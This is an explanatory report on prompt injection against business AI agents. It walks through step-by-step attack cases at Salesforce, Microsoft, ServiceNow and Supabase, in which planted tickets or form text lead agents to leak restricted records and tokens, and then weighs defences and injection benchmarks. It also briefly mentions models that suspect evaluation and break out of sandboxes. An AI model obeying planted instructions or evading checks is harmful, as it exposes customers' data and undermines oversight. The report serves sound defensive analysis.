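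The block has to cover every route by which data can leave. The ForcedLeak fix relied on an address check, which SalesBleed bypassed. After a 2025 flaw called EchoLeak, Microsoft stopped browsers from loading Copilot's images from arbitrary addresses. According to TechRadar's account of ReLeak, Cato then got data out through Teams, a background service that inspects uploaded files, and Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft has since patched all three.

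Restricting where an agent can send data also does little for instruction integrity. 三村 notes that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and doesn't prevent prompt injection. Even with a perfect address filter, an agent could still follow a stranger's instruction to change a record. The Slack approval step is the only repair in the table that addresses this, because an employee must approve the action before it takes effect.

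In April 2026, between the two Salesforce cases, Capsule Security disclosed that attackers could use public forms to extract data from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches. This was one of three disclosures about Agentforce in twelve months, all describing attacks that began with a form anyone could fill in.

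### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

Businesses use ServiceNow's software to run internal services such as IT support. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can pass work to one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, had shown how a planted ticket could exploit these handoffs.

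Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could access. One read support tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records across many tables. Three default settings let the first agent call on the second: the language model supported agents calling on each other, the software had placed both agents in the same team, and each was visible to the others. AppOmni notes that users often don't realise the software has grouped their agents.

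The attack then ran as follows:

1. Costello created a user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's.
2. As that user, he submitted a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, restricted ticket into this one, and to find help if it couldn't do so alone.
3. An administrator used the first agent on the ticket.
4. ServiceNow's software looked for an agent able to do the copying and found the second one.
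5. The second agent read the restricted ticket and pasted its contents into Costello's.
6. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read them.

Steps 4 and 5 ran with the administrator's permissions because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

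When one agent handed work to another, the search for a second agent considered only those in the same team, all deployed by the same administrator. A badly built search could have found an agent belonging to another business and broken the tenant boundary. The boundary that failed was between two users of the same tenant. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly blocked the low-privileged user from seeing the restricted ticket, but the agent fetched it for them.

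In the main demonstration, the data moved from one ticket to another within the same tenant, so a list of trusted web addresses like Salesforce's would not have blocked it.

Costello's attacker had an account, unlike an outsider who submits a Salesforce lead. But AppOmni warns about any agent that reads a field filled in by someone other than the agent's current user, which includes a ticket created from a stranger's email. The stranger couldn't open the ticket to collect the result, so they would need another way to get it out, such as the email route that Costello also tested.

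ServiceNow replied that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed but found this alarming, telling The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position has some merit, because customers want agents to pass work to each other, and an administrator can make this safer by requiring approval for powerful tools or by putting agents into separate teams. AppOmni recommends both measures. It also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

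Still, the vendor's reply affects who has to fix the problem. Salesforce accepted that it had a flaw and changed the service for its customers. If a vendor instead classes the behaviour as a setting, each customer has to learn about the problem and change its own configuration, and those that never read the new documentation stay exposed.

### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and there is little public evidence that criminals have done the same. ForcedLeak's score of 9.4 measures how much damage an attack could do, not whether one took place. Noma's report, copied to a security forum in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), describes what the flaw "could enable". Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused it, according to a copy of the article on updategamers (2025). 三村 found no confirmed exploitation of SalesBleed in public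 documents, and Cato found none of ReLeak.

The OECD's entry on the April 2026 disclosures labels the flaws as exploited in practice, but the label is poor evidence of a real attack. An AI system generated the entry's summary, which describes a discovery by Capsule and names no victim.

Businesses did lose CRM data in 2026 by other means. In June, the market-intelligence company Klue confirmed that an intruder had got into the systems that connect it to its customers' software. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the intruder reached data in Salesforce and other sales platforms, including data belonging to several security companies. The attack exploited OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without the user's password. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, reports that a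 November incident involving third-party applications affected data in some customers' Salesforce systems. Neither account mentions prompt injection.

Criminals may not have needed to plant instructions in sales leads, because an intruder with a working OAuth connection can query a CRM directly, and one compromised supplier may hold connections to many businesses. A planted lead reaches one business at a time and works only if an agent reads it and follows the instructions.

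The other explanation is that some attacks have succeeded without anyone noticing. Such a theft produces no failed login or unfamiliar account. The log shows an employee asking about a lead and an agent making queries it was permitted to make, and the lead looks like hundreds of others unless somebody reads it closely. An investigator would have to connect one outgoing request to a form that a stranger submitted weeks earlier, and a log that records only users and permissions does not contain that connection.

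## Would stricter limits on data access have stopped these attacks?

In several of these attacks, the agent could read much more than its task required. Salesforce's subagent could query customer accounts while it processed a lead, and ServiceNow's second agent had an administrator's permissions. Letting agents read less would have prevented some of the damage, and it works however badly the model behaves.

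### The case for data boundaries

Row-level security still protects another tenant's records when an injected instruction makes an agent ask for them, which is why Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for agents. SurrealDB's *Even a jailbroken LLM can't exceed its database permissions* makes a similar case. Both companies sell databases, but the argument is sound as long as the agent can't change which tenant its session belongs to. Under the PostgreSQL rule shown earlier, an agent free to run any SQL command could change its session's tenant, much as some of Baig and colleagues' hotel agents overwrote the file that named their hotel.

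The boundary also matters more with agents than with ordinary software. As Cockroach Labs explains, a failure in an ordinary application returns the wrong data to one requester and usually shows up in the logs. An agent may act on the wrong data, write it to other systems and make dozens of further tool calls before anyone notices. How far the damage spreads depends on what the agent can access.

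Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrower access separately from the model's behaviour. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each with a hostile instruction in the content the model read. Once the model had chosen its next request, the test software submitted that same request with a broad credential and with three kinds of credential limited to the actions and resources the task needed. Since the request was identical each time, any difference in the outcome came from the credential.

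The models made 6,374 valid choices after reading the hostile text, and 2,054 of those choices were requests outside the task. With the broad credential, 1,649 of those requests took effect, and the rest failed for other reasons. None took effect with any of the narrow credentials, which also never blocked a request that the task allowed.

The hostile text still steered the models just as often, because the credential only limited what they could do afterward. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result when a service enforces such a limit correctly. Writing the limits is harder. Each scenario in the experiment came with a reviewed list of permitted actions, but a business would need a reliable way to produce one for every request its employees might make.

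### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent such as Cursor query them. In July 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how a support ticket could turn that agent against its own user. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes from the report. The imaginary business in the demonstration kept its support tickets in the same database as a table of integration tokens, the secret keys that let its software connect to other services. The attack took five steps:

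1. A customer filed a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the tokens into the ticket's message thread.
2. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent read the customer's message and then queried the token table.
4. It added the tokens to the thread as a new message.
5. The customer opened the ticket and read them.

The customer could then delete the message, according to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, so the developer might never have seen it.

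Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the business's access rules, which were sensible for people. Row-level security limited the customer to creating their own ticket and messages. A support employee could see and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables, so neither the customer nor the employee could have read the tokens directly. The developer's agent, however, connected with a credential called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security by design.

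Supabase's own tenant isolation was not at fault, because the tickets, the tokens and the agent all belonged to one customer and the attack never had to reach another customer's database.

### Supabase's reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. It agreed that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards could leak data, and said the risk applied to any vendor's MCP server. It also said that no customer had reported such a leak, and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, though the server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". Supabase's and General Analysis's accounts seem to conflict, but both are accurate, because the database enforced row-level security and the agent's credential was exempt from it.

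Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main recommendation was that developers never connect an agent directly to production data, and instead use a test database or one with the personal details disguised. It also advised them to switch off tools they don't need, log every query and approve each tool call by hand, though it warned that people tire of approving them.

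A test database would have stopped this attack because it would have held no real tokens. Using one is good advice for a developer building software, but a help-desk agent has to work with real tickets.

Supabase also offers a setting that limits the agent to one project, roughly one application and its database. This protects a developer's other projects, but it would not have protected the tokens, which were in the same project as the ticket. A read-only setting would have blocked the message that delivered the tokens, though Supabase still calls prompt injection its "number one concern" in that mode.

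Developers have to make sure both settings are on. In July 2026 Supabase recommended them as defaults in its code repository and included them in the connection addresses its dashboard generated. A developer who used the plain address got neither, and the agent could reach every project in the organisation. Supabase announced in September 2025 that it was working on tokens with finer permissions, but in May 2026 the company still told developers in its documentation to grant write access to everything on the list if they registered their own connection.

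### The same ticket under three identities

If the developer's agent had connected with a different identity, the ticket, the request and the model would have been the same, and the model would still have followed whatever instruction the customer planted. The customer could also have changed the instruction to suit what the agent could reach.

| | Unrestricted credential | Support employee's rights | Ticket author's rights |
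|---|---|---|---|
| **What the instruction can read** | Every table, including the tokens | All customers' tickets and messages | The author's own ticket |
| **What it can change** | Any record | Tickets and messages | The author's own thread |
| **What it can send to the author** | Anything in the database | Other customers' messages | Only what the author can already see |
| **Can the agent list the latest tickets?** | Yes | Yes | No |

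Replacing the unrestricted credential with the support employee's rights makes a large difference, because the agent can no longer access the tokens, which might open the business's accounts with other services. But the customer can ask for other people's tickets instead, and the agent can paste them into the thread because replying to tickets is part of a support employee's job.

The developer of Tansive, a tool for controlling agents, reran the attack with narrower access, using a filter in front of the database that checked each query against the agent's role. One role could use every table except the one holding the tokens, so the filter rejected the query for them. Another role could read the tokens but not customers' messages, so the planted instruction never reached the model. However, the published settings for that role blocked only the messages table, so any text a customer could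 enter in the tickets table would still have reached the model.

Both roles stopped the token theft by keeping the tokens apart from the attacker's text. That works well when no task needs both. Listing support tickets never required access to integration tokens, so the business would have lost nothing. But the first role still left other customers' messages exposed, because they are in the same table as the attacker's.

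Only limiting the agent to the ticket author's rights removes the attacker's gain entirely. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent reading email from strangers should have only the tools a stranger would be allowed to use.

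The cost of this rule can be written down. Let *R*(*x*) be the records that *x* can read. If an injected instruction can send data back to its author, the author can gain

*R*(agent) − *R*(author),

meaning every record that the agent can read and the author can't. The gain is zero only if *R*(agent) ⊆ *R*(author). But the agent also has to read the records its task requires, *T*, so *T* ⊆ *R*(agent). Both conditions can hold only if *T* ⊆ *R*(author), which means the task needs nothing that the author isn't allowed to see.

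Some tasks meet that condition. If a customer asks the kitchen shop's website where their parcel is, the agent needs only that customer's orders. SurrealDB recommends signing the agent in as the end user, so that it can see only that user's records. If the customer planted an instruction, the agent could then retrieve only that customer's own data, and it could still answer questions about the parcel.

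An employee's agent, by contrast, has to read messages from many customers to work through the morning's tickets, and those customers aren't allowed to see each other's messages. It may also need stock levels, internal notes or a record of earlier refunds. It can't do this work with only one customer's permissions. If it keeps only the permissions shared by all the customers whose tickets it has read, it may have almost none left.

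### What isolation achieves

Tenant isolation does not stop prompt injection, but it limits how much data one successful attack can expose. Suppose the help desk serves 400 businesses with 5,000 customers each. An agent with access to every tenant could expose the data of 2 million people, while an agent restricted to one tenant could expose the data of at most 5,000.

If an injection succeeds with probability *p* and the agent can then reach *N* people's records, the expected number of people exposed is at most *pN*. Restricting the agent to one of 400 equal tenants divides *N* by 400. To match this by improving the model, the software company would have to reduce *p* from, say, 5 percent to 0.0125 percent, and show that it stayed there as attackers changed their wording. But the restriction doesn't help the kitchen shop, because all 5,000 of its customers are still at risk.

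A 2025 breach at the software company Salesloft shows what happens without such a limit. According to Cockroach Labs, intruders moved from Salesloft's code repositories into its Drift product, then used Drift's connections to other software. The breach affected more than 700 organisations. It did not depend on a planted instruction, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection could do similar harm if it had equally broad connections.

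An auditor can also check an isolation rule without knowing anything about the model. They can read the rule, sign in as one tenant and try to retrieve another tenant's rows from every table. If the database blocks these attempts, it will also block an agent using the same identity, whatever instructions the agent has read. Testing a model for prompt injection is less conclusive because it shows only how the model responded to the attacks someone tried. After an incident, investigators can use the agent's permissions to determine which records it could have reached, so the shop knows whose data to check even if the logs are incomplete.

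This assurance depends on the agent's real credentials. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that data analysis agents may connect through a shared service account with broader rights than the employee asking the question. The database then applies the account's permissions, so an auditor who checked only the employee's permissions would misjudge what data the agent could reach.

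Cockroach Labs, a database vendor, acknowledges that row-level security "does not stop prompt injection" and that database isolation alone would not have prevented ForcedLeak, the ServiceNow attack or the Salesloft breach. It describes the remaining danger as a tenant planting instructions in its own records, but in ForcedLeak and the Supabase demonstration, the instructions came from an outsider and the tenant was the victim.

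### Smaller partitions

If a boundary around each tenant limits the damage, smaller boundaries should limit it further. The kitchen shop could restrict its agent to the permissions of the employee using it, or give it credentials that work only for the current ticket or a single task.

Limiting access to one case would have helped a great deal with the stranger's ticket. The agent would start a new session for each ticket, with access only to that message, the sender's account and the order in question, so the instruction to look up another customer would fail. This also suits support teams, which answer most complaints one at a time.

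It suits other jobs less well. If a manager asks which products caused the most complaints this month, the agent has to read hundreds of tickets. A poisoned ticket is then in the same session as everyone else's, and the agent has permission to read them all.

Wang and colleagues point out that individually legitimate queries may together disclose something sensitive, and that ordinary database access controls may miss this. A rule that checks each query on its own has no record of what the agent learned from earlier queries.

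Even a credential limited to a single task lets the agent do that task. The stranger's ticket was about a late parcel, so an agent asked to resolve it may need to refund that order. If the stranger's instruction asks for the same refund, a check on the action and the order can't distinguish it from a legitimate refund. Hagverdiyev found a similar case in an early trial, where an agent repeated a legitimate payment. The credential allowed payments to that recipient but didn't specify how many.

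*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) examines this limit with coding agents that had to fix a bug in a small Python project. An attacker's instruction appeared in places such as the project's documentation, a code comment or test output. The strongest shared policy used for comparison was written for each task before any agent saw the hostile text. It could remove permissions the repair didn't need, but it had to allow an attack that used a permission the repair did need. To separate the attack from the repair, the paper's system gave different agents different permissions, so the agent that read the hostile text might lack the permission the attack required.

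### When the agent must read the poisoned record

A narrower boundary can keep almost every other record away from an agent answering a ticket, but it can't keep out the ticket itself. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a merchant who writes a malicious description of a tea on an online marketplace. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and deletes a table of users. An access rule could stop the deletion, but the agent would still be allowed to read the description.

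They propose a different kind of database rule, which follows data through a query. Each row has a mark showing whether someone has checked it, and anything that a user or agent writes starts out unchecked. The rule drops any result that depends on an unchecked row:

if *v* contributes to *o*, then *v* must be checked,

where *v* is a stored value and *o* is a row that the query returns. Unlike a tenant filter, this would stop the stranger's words from reaching the model even though the shop owns the ticket. It would also catch them if a query had combined them with other data.

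*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) goes further for data analysis. It classifies any database that outsiders can change as an insecure source, and proposes that the model write a program without seeing the data. Ordinary code then runs the program. The kitchen shop could use this design to chart how many tickets arrived each day, and an instruction planted in a ticket would never reach the model. The chart could still reveal private information if the program selected the wrong data.

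Neither method by itself lets the agent answer a complaint. A program that counts tickets can't judge whether a customer has a reasonable grievance. Under the rule from Summers and colleagues, the shop's agent would see no new tickets until a person or a program had marked them as checked. An employee could read each one first, but then the agent would save much less work. An automatic check would have to recognise every way of wording an instruction to a model.

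## Can the model be relied on to ignore instructions in what it reads?

An agent has to read the stranger's ticket to answer it, so the shop depends on the model to treat the planted instruction as text and not as an order. The best models now do this almost every time. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single injection attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. But in a coding test described in the same document, a stronger attacker succeeded in 57 percent of attempts against the same product.

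### Four defences

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. For example, the application can put the ticket between tags and tell the model to treat anything inside them as material to work on. David C writes that Microsoft made injection harder with such markings, and that even ordinary XML tags can help. But the model still processes the tagged text, and nothing forces it to treat the tags as the developer intended. In AgentSecBench, boundary marks reduced one kind of attack and made another worse.

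Developers can also train the model to rank its sources, with the operator first, then the user, then whatever the tools return. They give it examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. This changes the model itself, so the protection carries over to every application that uses it. However, training only lowers the probability that the model will take a forbidden action after reading text like the training examples and, if the training generalises well, other text too. Nobody can yet inspect a large model and show that this probability is zero for every ticket a stranger might write.

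Ranking also leaves the model to decide which requests in untrusted text the sender is entitled to make. For example, an honest customer may ask the shop to send a replacement to a different address. The wording alone can't establish whether the sender is entitled to make that request.

A third defence is a classifier that scans text before the agent acts on it. Anthropic runs what it calls probes in many of its products to inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Every such classifier misses some attacks and flags some honest messages. Suppose the help desk receives 10,000 tickets a month, of which 10 are poisoned, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the poisoned ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 9 attacks and about 100 honest tickets, so most of the flagged tickets are harmless. A less sensitive setting would flag fewer honest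 tickets but miss more attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The fourth defence is a classifier that reviews the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. The attacker's wording matters less, since emailing a customer's details to an unknown address looks suspicious whatever prompted it. But the classifier may miss a malicious refund for a late parcel, because it looks like any other refund. Anthropic combines this classifier with its probes in auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. An attack then has to get past both the probes, which check what the agent reads, and the classifier, which checks what it tries to do.

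If the first check misses a share *m*₁ of attacks and the second a share *m*₂, and the misses are independent, together they miss a share *m*₁*m*₂. Two checks that each miss 10 percent would then let through 1 percent. But if the same attacks tend to get past both, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10 percent.

### What the benchmarks measured

Resistance to injection has improved quickly. In November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. Attacks on rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92 percent of the time.

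By 2026, Claude models were scoring close to the maximum on several older tests, so Anthropic switched to a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try prompt injection attacks on leading models. It selects attacks that work on several models, then replays them against models that were not in the competition. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The July figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from the Fable 5.1 card.

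| Version of the benchmark | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's attack success rate doubled between July and September, although the model itself hadn't changed. Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had changed how it ran the model. Rates are therefore comparable only within the same version of the test, and the fall from Opus 4.5's 4.7 percent to Opus 5's 0.2 percent spans two benchmarks. Still, the improvement is real, since Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on one version and Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the next.

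Differences between developers are larger. In September, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time. For most others, the rate was between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the result, though Gray Swan ran the tests. A software company that changes its model supplier to save money could make its customers' agents many times easier to hijack.

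Choosing a cheaper model from the same supplier has a smaller effect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October for fast, repetitive work, was less resistant to hidden commands on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. In other tests, Haiku largely matched Anthropic's leading models. A help desk that processes thousands of tickets a day is likely to choose a model like this.

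Opus 5.5 came out in late September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some situations.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 percent of coding cases and 0.0 percent of cases where it called tools. The kitchen shop's agent looks up accounts and issues refunds through tool calls, so it belongs in the safest group. An agent that operates an old accounting program by looking at the screen and clicking buttons belongs in the group where attacks succeeded most often. A similar gap appeared in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. VentureBeat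 reported that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed, while a single attempt against the model operating a screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

Anthropic tested how much the extra classifiers help protect agents that use a web browser. It ran Opus 5 through 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, spread over 11 scenarios, and none succeeded with auto mode on. In a later set of 110 scenarios, the success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64 percent to zero. These are excellent results, but a test of this size can't show that the true rate is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, up to about 2.3 percent of situations could still be vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence. The attacks in the later set were also first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

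### An attacker who can practise

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, while a real attacker can see what failed and change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defences, including some that had looked very strong in their developers' own tests. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks.

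It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gives it 200 attempts at each of them. In September, the existing version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts.

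| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded | With probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The two versions of Shade attacked the same Opus 5 in the same scenarios, so the jump in attack success rate from under 3 percent to over 90 percent came from the attacker's training. A low success rate therefore partly reflects how good the attacker was.

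The table also shows that the defences don't fail independently. Probes stopped about 80 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19 percent of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. If they had been as effective for Sonnet 5, its attack success rate would have been about 4 percent instead of 15.76 percent. The attacks that could fool Sonnet 5, the more resistant model, were probably also the hardest for the probes to detect.

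Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test was on an older model, Opus 4.8. The product includes a separate classifier that detects requests about hacking and passes them to Opus 4.8, which happened to about 64 percent of requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. This is encouraging, but not quite a fair test of Fable 5.1, because the classifier may have removed the attacks most likely to work. A safeguard against one danger can therefore send a business's tickets to a model that is weaker against another. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

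Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the September test, Shade succeeded in 3.57 percent of attempts against Opus 5 operating a screen with its step-by-step reasoning off, and 0.18 percent with it on. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.39 percent without reasoning in July, but Gray Swan later found that reasoning had been on in those runs, an error corrected for the September test. A company that turns reasoning off to make its agent faster and cheaper may lose much of the reported resistance to these attacks.

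Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test highly permissive and does not expect real attackers to do so well, because they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and each failed attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice. That is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is weaker for software that anyone can rent. An attacker could subscribe to the kitchen shop's help-desk service as an ordinary tenant and practise on their own copy of the agent, with no victim to complain about the failures. Tenant isolation would not prevent this, even when working perfectly. The software company could still look for this kind of practising, and David C recommends logging enough to spot failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

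### Ten thousand poisoned tickets

Suppose attackers place 10,000 poisoned tickets across the 400 businesses on the help desk, 25 in each, and an agent reads each ticket once. At Opus 5's July rate of 0.2 percent per attempt, the expected number of successes is

10,000 × 0.002 = 20.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is almost 100 percent. It passes 50 percent after 347 tickets. For a single shop with 25 poisoned tickets, the chance is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 5 percent. The software company should therefore expect incidents among its customers, even though any one shop will probably have none.

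However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. The next table compares the measured success rates for repeated attempts with the rates we would expect from the single-attempt rate if the attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
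| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Repeating an attack raised its chance of success less than it would have if the attempts were independent, most likely because some scenarios resist many attempts while others fail after a few. The risk to a business therefore depends on which kind of scenario its agent is in.

Correlation can also make the total much less predictable. Suppose all 10,000 tickets contain the same text, and there is a 0.2 percent chance that this text works on the model every time and otherwise it never works. The expected number of successes is still 20, but there is a 1 in 500 chance that all 10,000 attacks succeed, and otherwise none do. Businesses that share a help desk usually share its model too, so an attack that works on one may work on many of them, even though no data crosses between tenants.

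Fewer than 20 attacks would probably succeed, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models, and most people who try this will write worse ones. Its Claude results also exclude the probes that Anthropic runs in many of its own products. Some poisoned tickets would also reach agents that lack the tools to do what the attacker wants.

The true number could also be much higher. The benchmark reports only on models that competitors did not target, because attacks tend to work better on the model they were written for. An attacker who targets the help desk's own model has that advantage, and Shade's results show how much practice can help. Agents may also read the same ticket several times, which gives the attack more chances to work.

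Models may also behave differently in tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's remark was about evaluations in general, but if a model were more careful whenever it suspected a test, its scores on injection tests would look better than its performance on real tickets.

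### Can a business treat it as an ordinary risk?

One could argue that companies can treat prompt injection like card fraud and phishing, which they can't eliminate but manage with limits, monitoring and insurance. On some benchmarks, attacks succeed well under 1 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* shows how far opinion had moved by July 2026, at least about browser agents with Anthropic's safeguards. The article also notes that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

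David C gave the National Cyber Security Centre's view that same month, comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query. Attackers have used SQL injection for nearly 30 years, but it peaked around 2010 and is now rare because programmers adopted a way to separate commands from data. Language models lack that separation. Marking, training and detection only imitate it, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He writes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

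The two positions overlap. David C also calls injection a residual risk that organisations have to manage, and a rate of 0.1 percent is consistent with the claim that the rate will never reach zero. They differ over how far to rely on the model's good behaviour. A bank can manage fraud because it has years of losses from which to estimate next year's, and it can limit the loss from one bad payment. The public record of prompt injection consists mostly of researchers' demonstrations, so nobody has a comparable history of losses. The benchmark rates are a poor substitute because a better-trained attacker can raise one from 3 percent to 91 percent. David C advises putting most of the effort into ordinary code that limits what the agent can do, which still works when the model is fooled.

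The size of each loss matters at least as much as the success rate. If an injected instruction can at most refund one $40 order, the 20 expected successes cost $800, which a software company could treat as a business expense. If each success instead exposes a different shop's 5,000 customers, 20 successes expose 100,000 people.

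## How can permission to read be separated from permission to act?

A support agent has to read strangers' tickets, but it doesn't need permission to send email or move money in the same session. Most products grant both kinds of permission together.

### Why agents get both at once

An agent usually acts under an existing identity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a help page about agents that companies build for repeated tasks, describes two options for builders. The agent can use the account of whoever runs it and inherit that person's role in each connected app, or it can use a shared account of its own, so that everyone who runs it acts through the same permissions.

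A support employee at the kitchen shop can read tickets and issue refunds because one person does both jobs. The shop trusts the employee to refuse a refund when a ticket is dishonest. An agent that inherits the role gets both permissions, whether or not its judgement deserves the same trust.

Access scopes cause a similar problem. When an employee connects an agent to a mailbox, they approve scopes such as reading and sending mail. These scopes stay the same whatever the agent reads, so the mail service accepts the agent's next message regardless of what it has just read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a connection is not permission to use everything it offers. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Renewing it might pass every check on vendor and amount, but would commit the company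 to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a single connection can supply all three parts: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. For example, GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes where an outsider could see them. The danger can also arise when a user connects tools from different vendors, in which case no single vendor can fix it.

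The trifecta covers only theft. If the stranger's ticket makes the agent refund an order, no private data leaves the shop. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is broader. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
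- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person has to approve what it does, or some other reliable check has to take the person's place. The two rules treat the shop's agent differently:

| What a hijacked agent does | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a customer's details to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
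| Refunds the stranger's order | Not covered | Covered |
| Changes another customer's delivery address | Not covered | Covered |
| Gives an employee a false summary | Not covered | Not covered |

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition of state changes but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) can do harm without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B can change only things like the contents of a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

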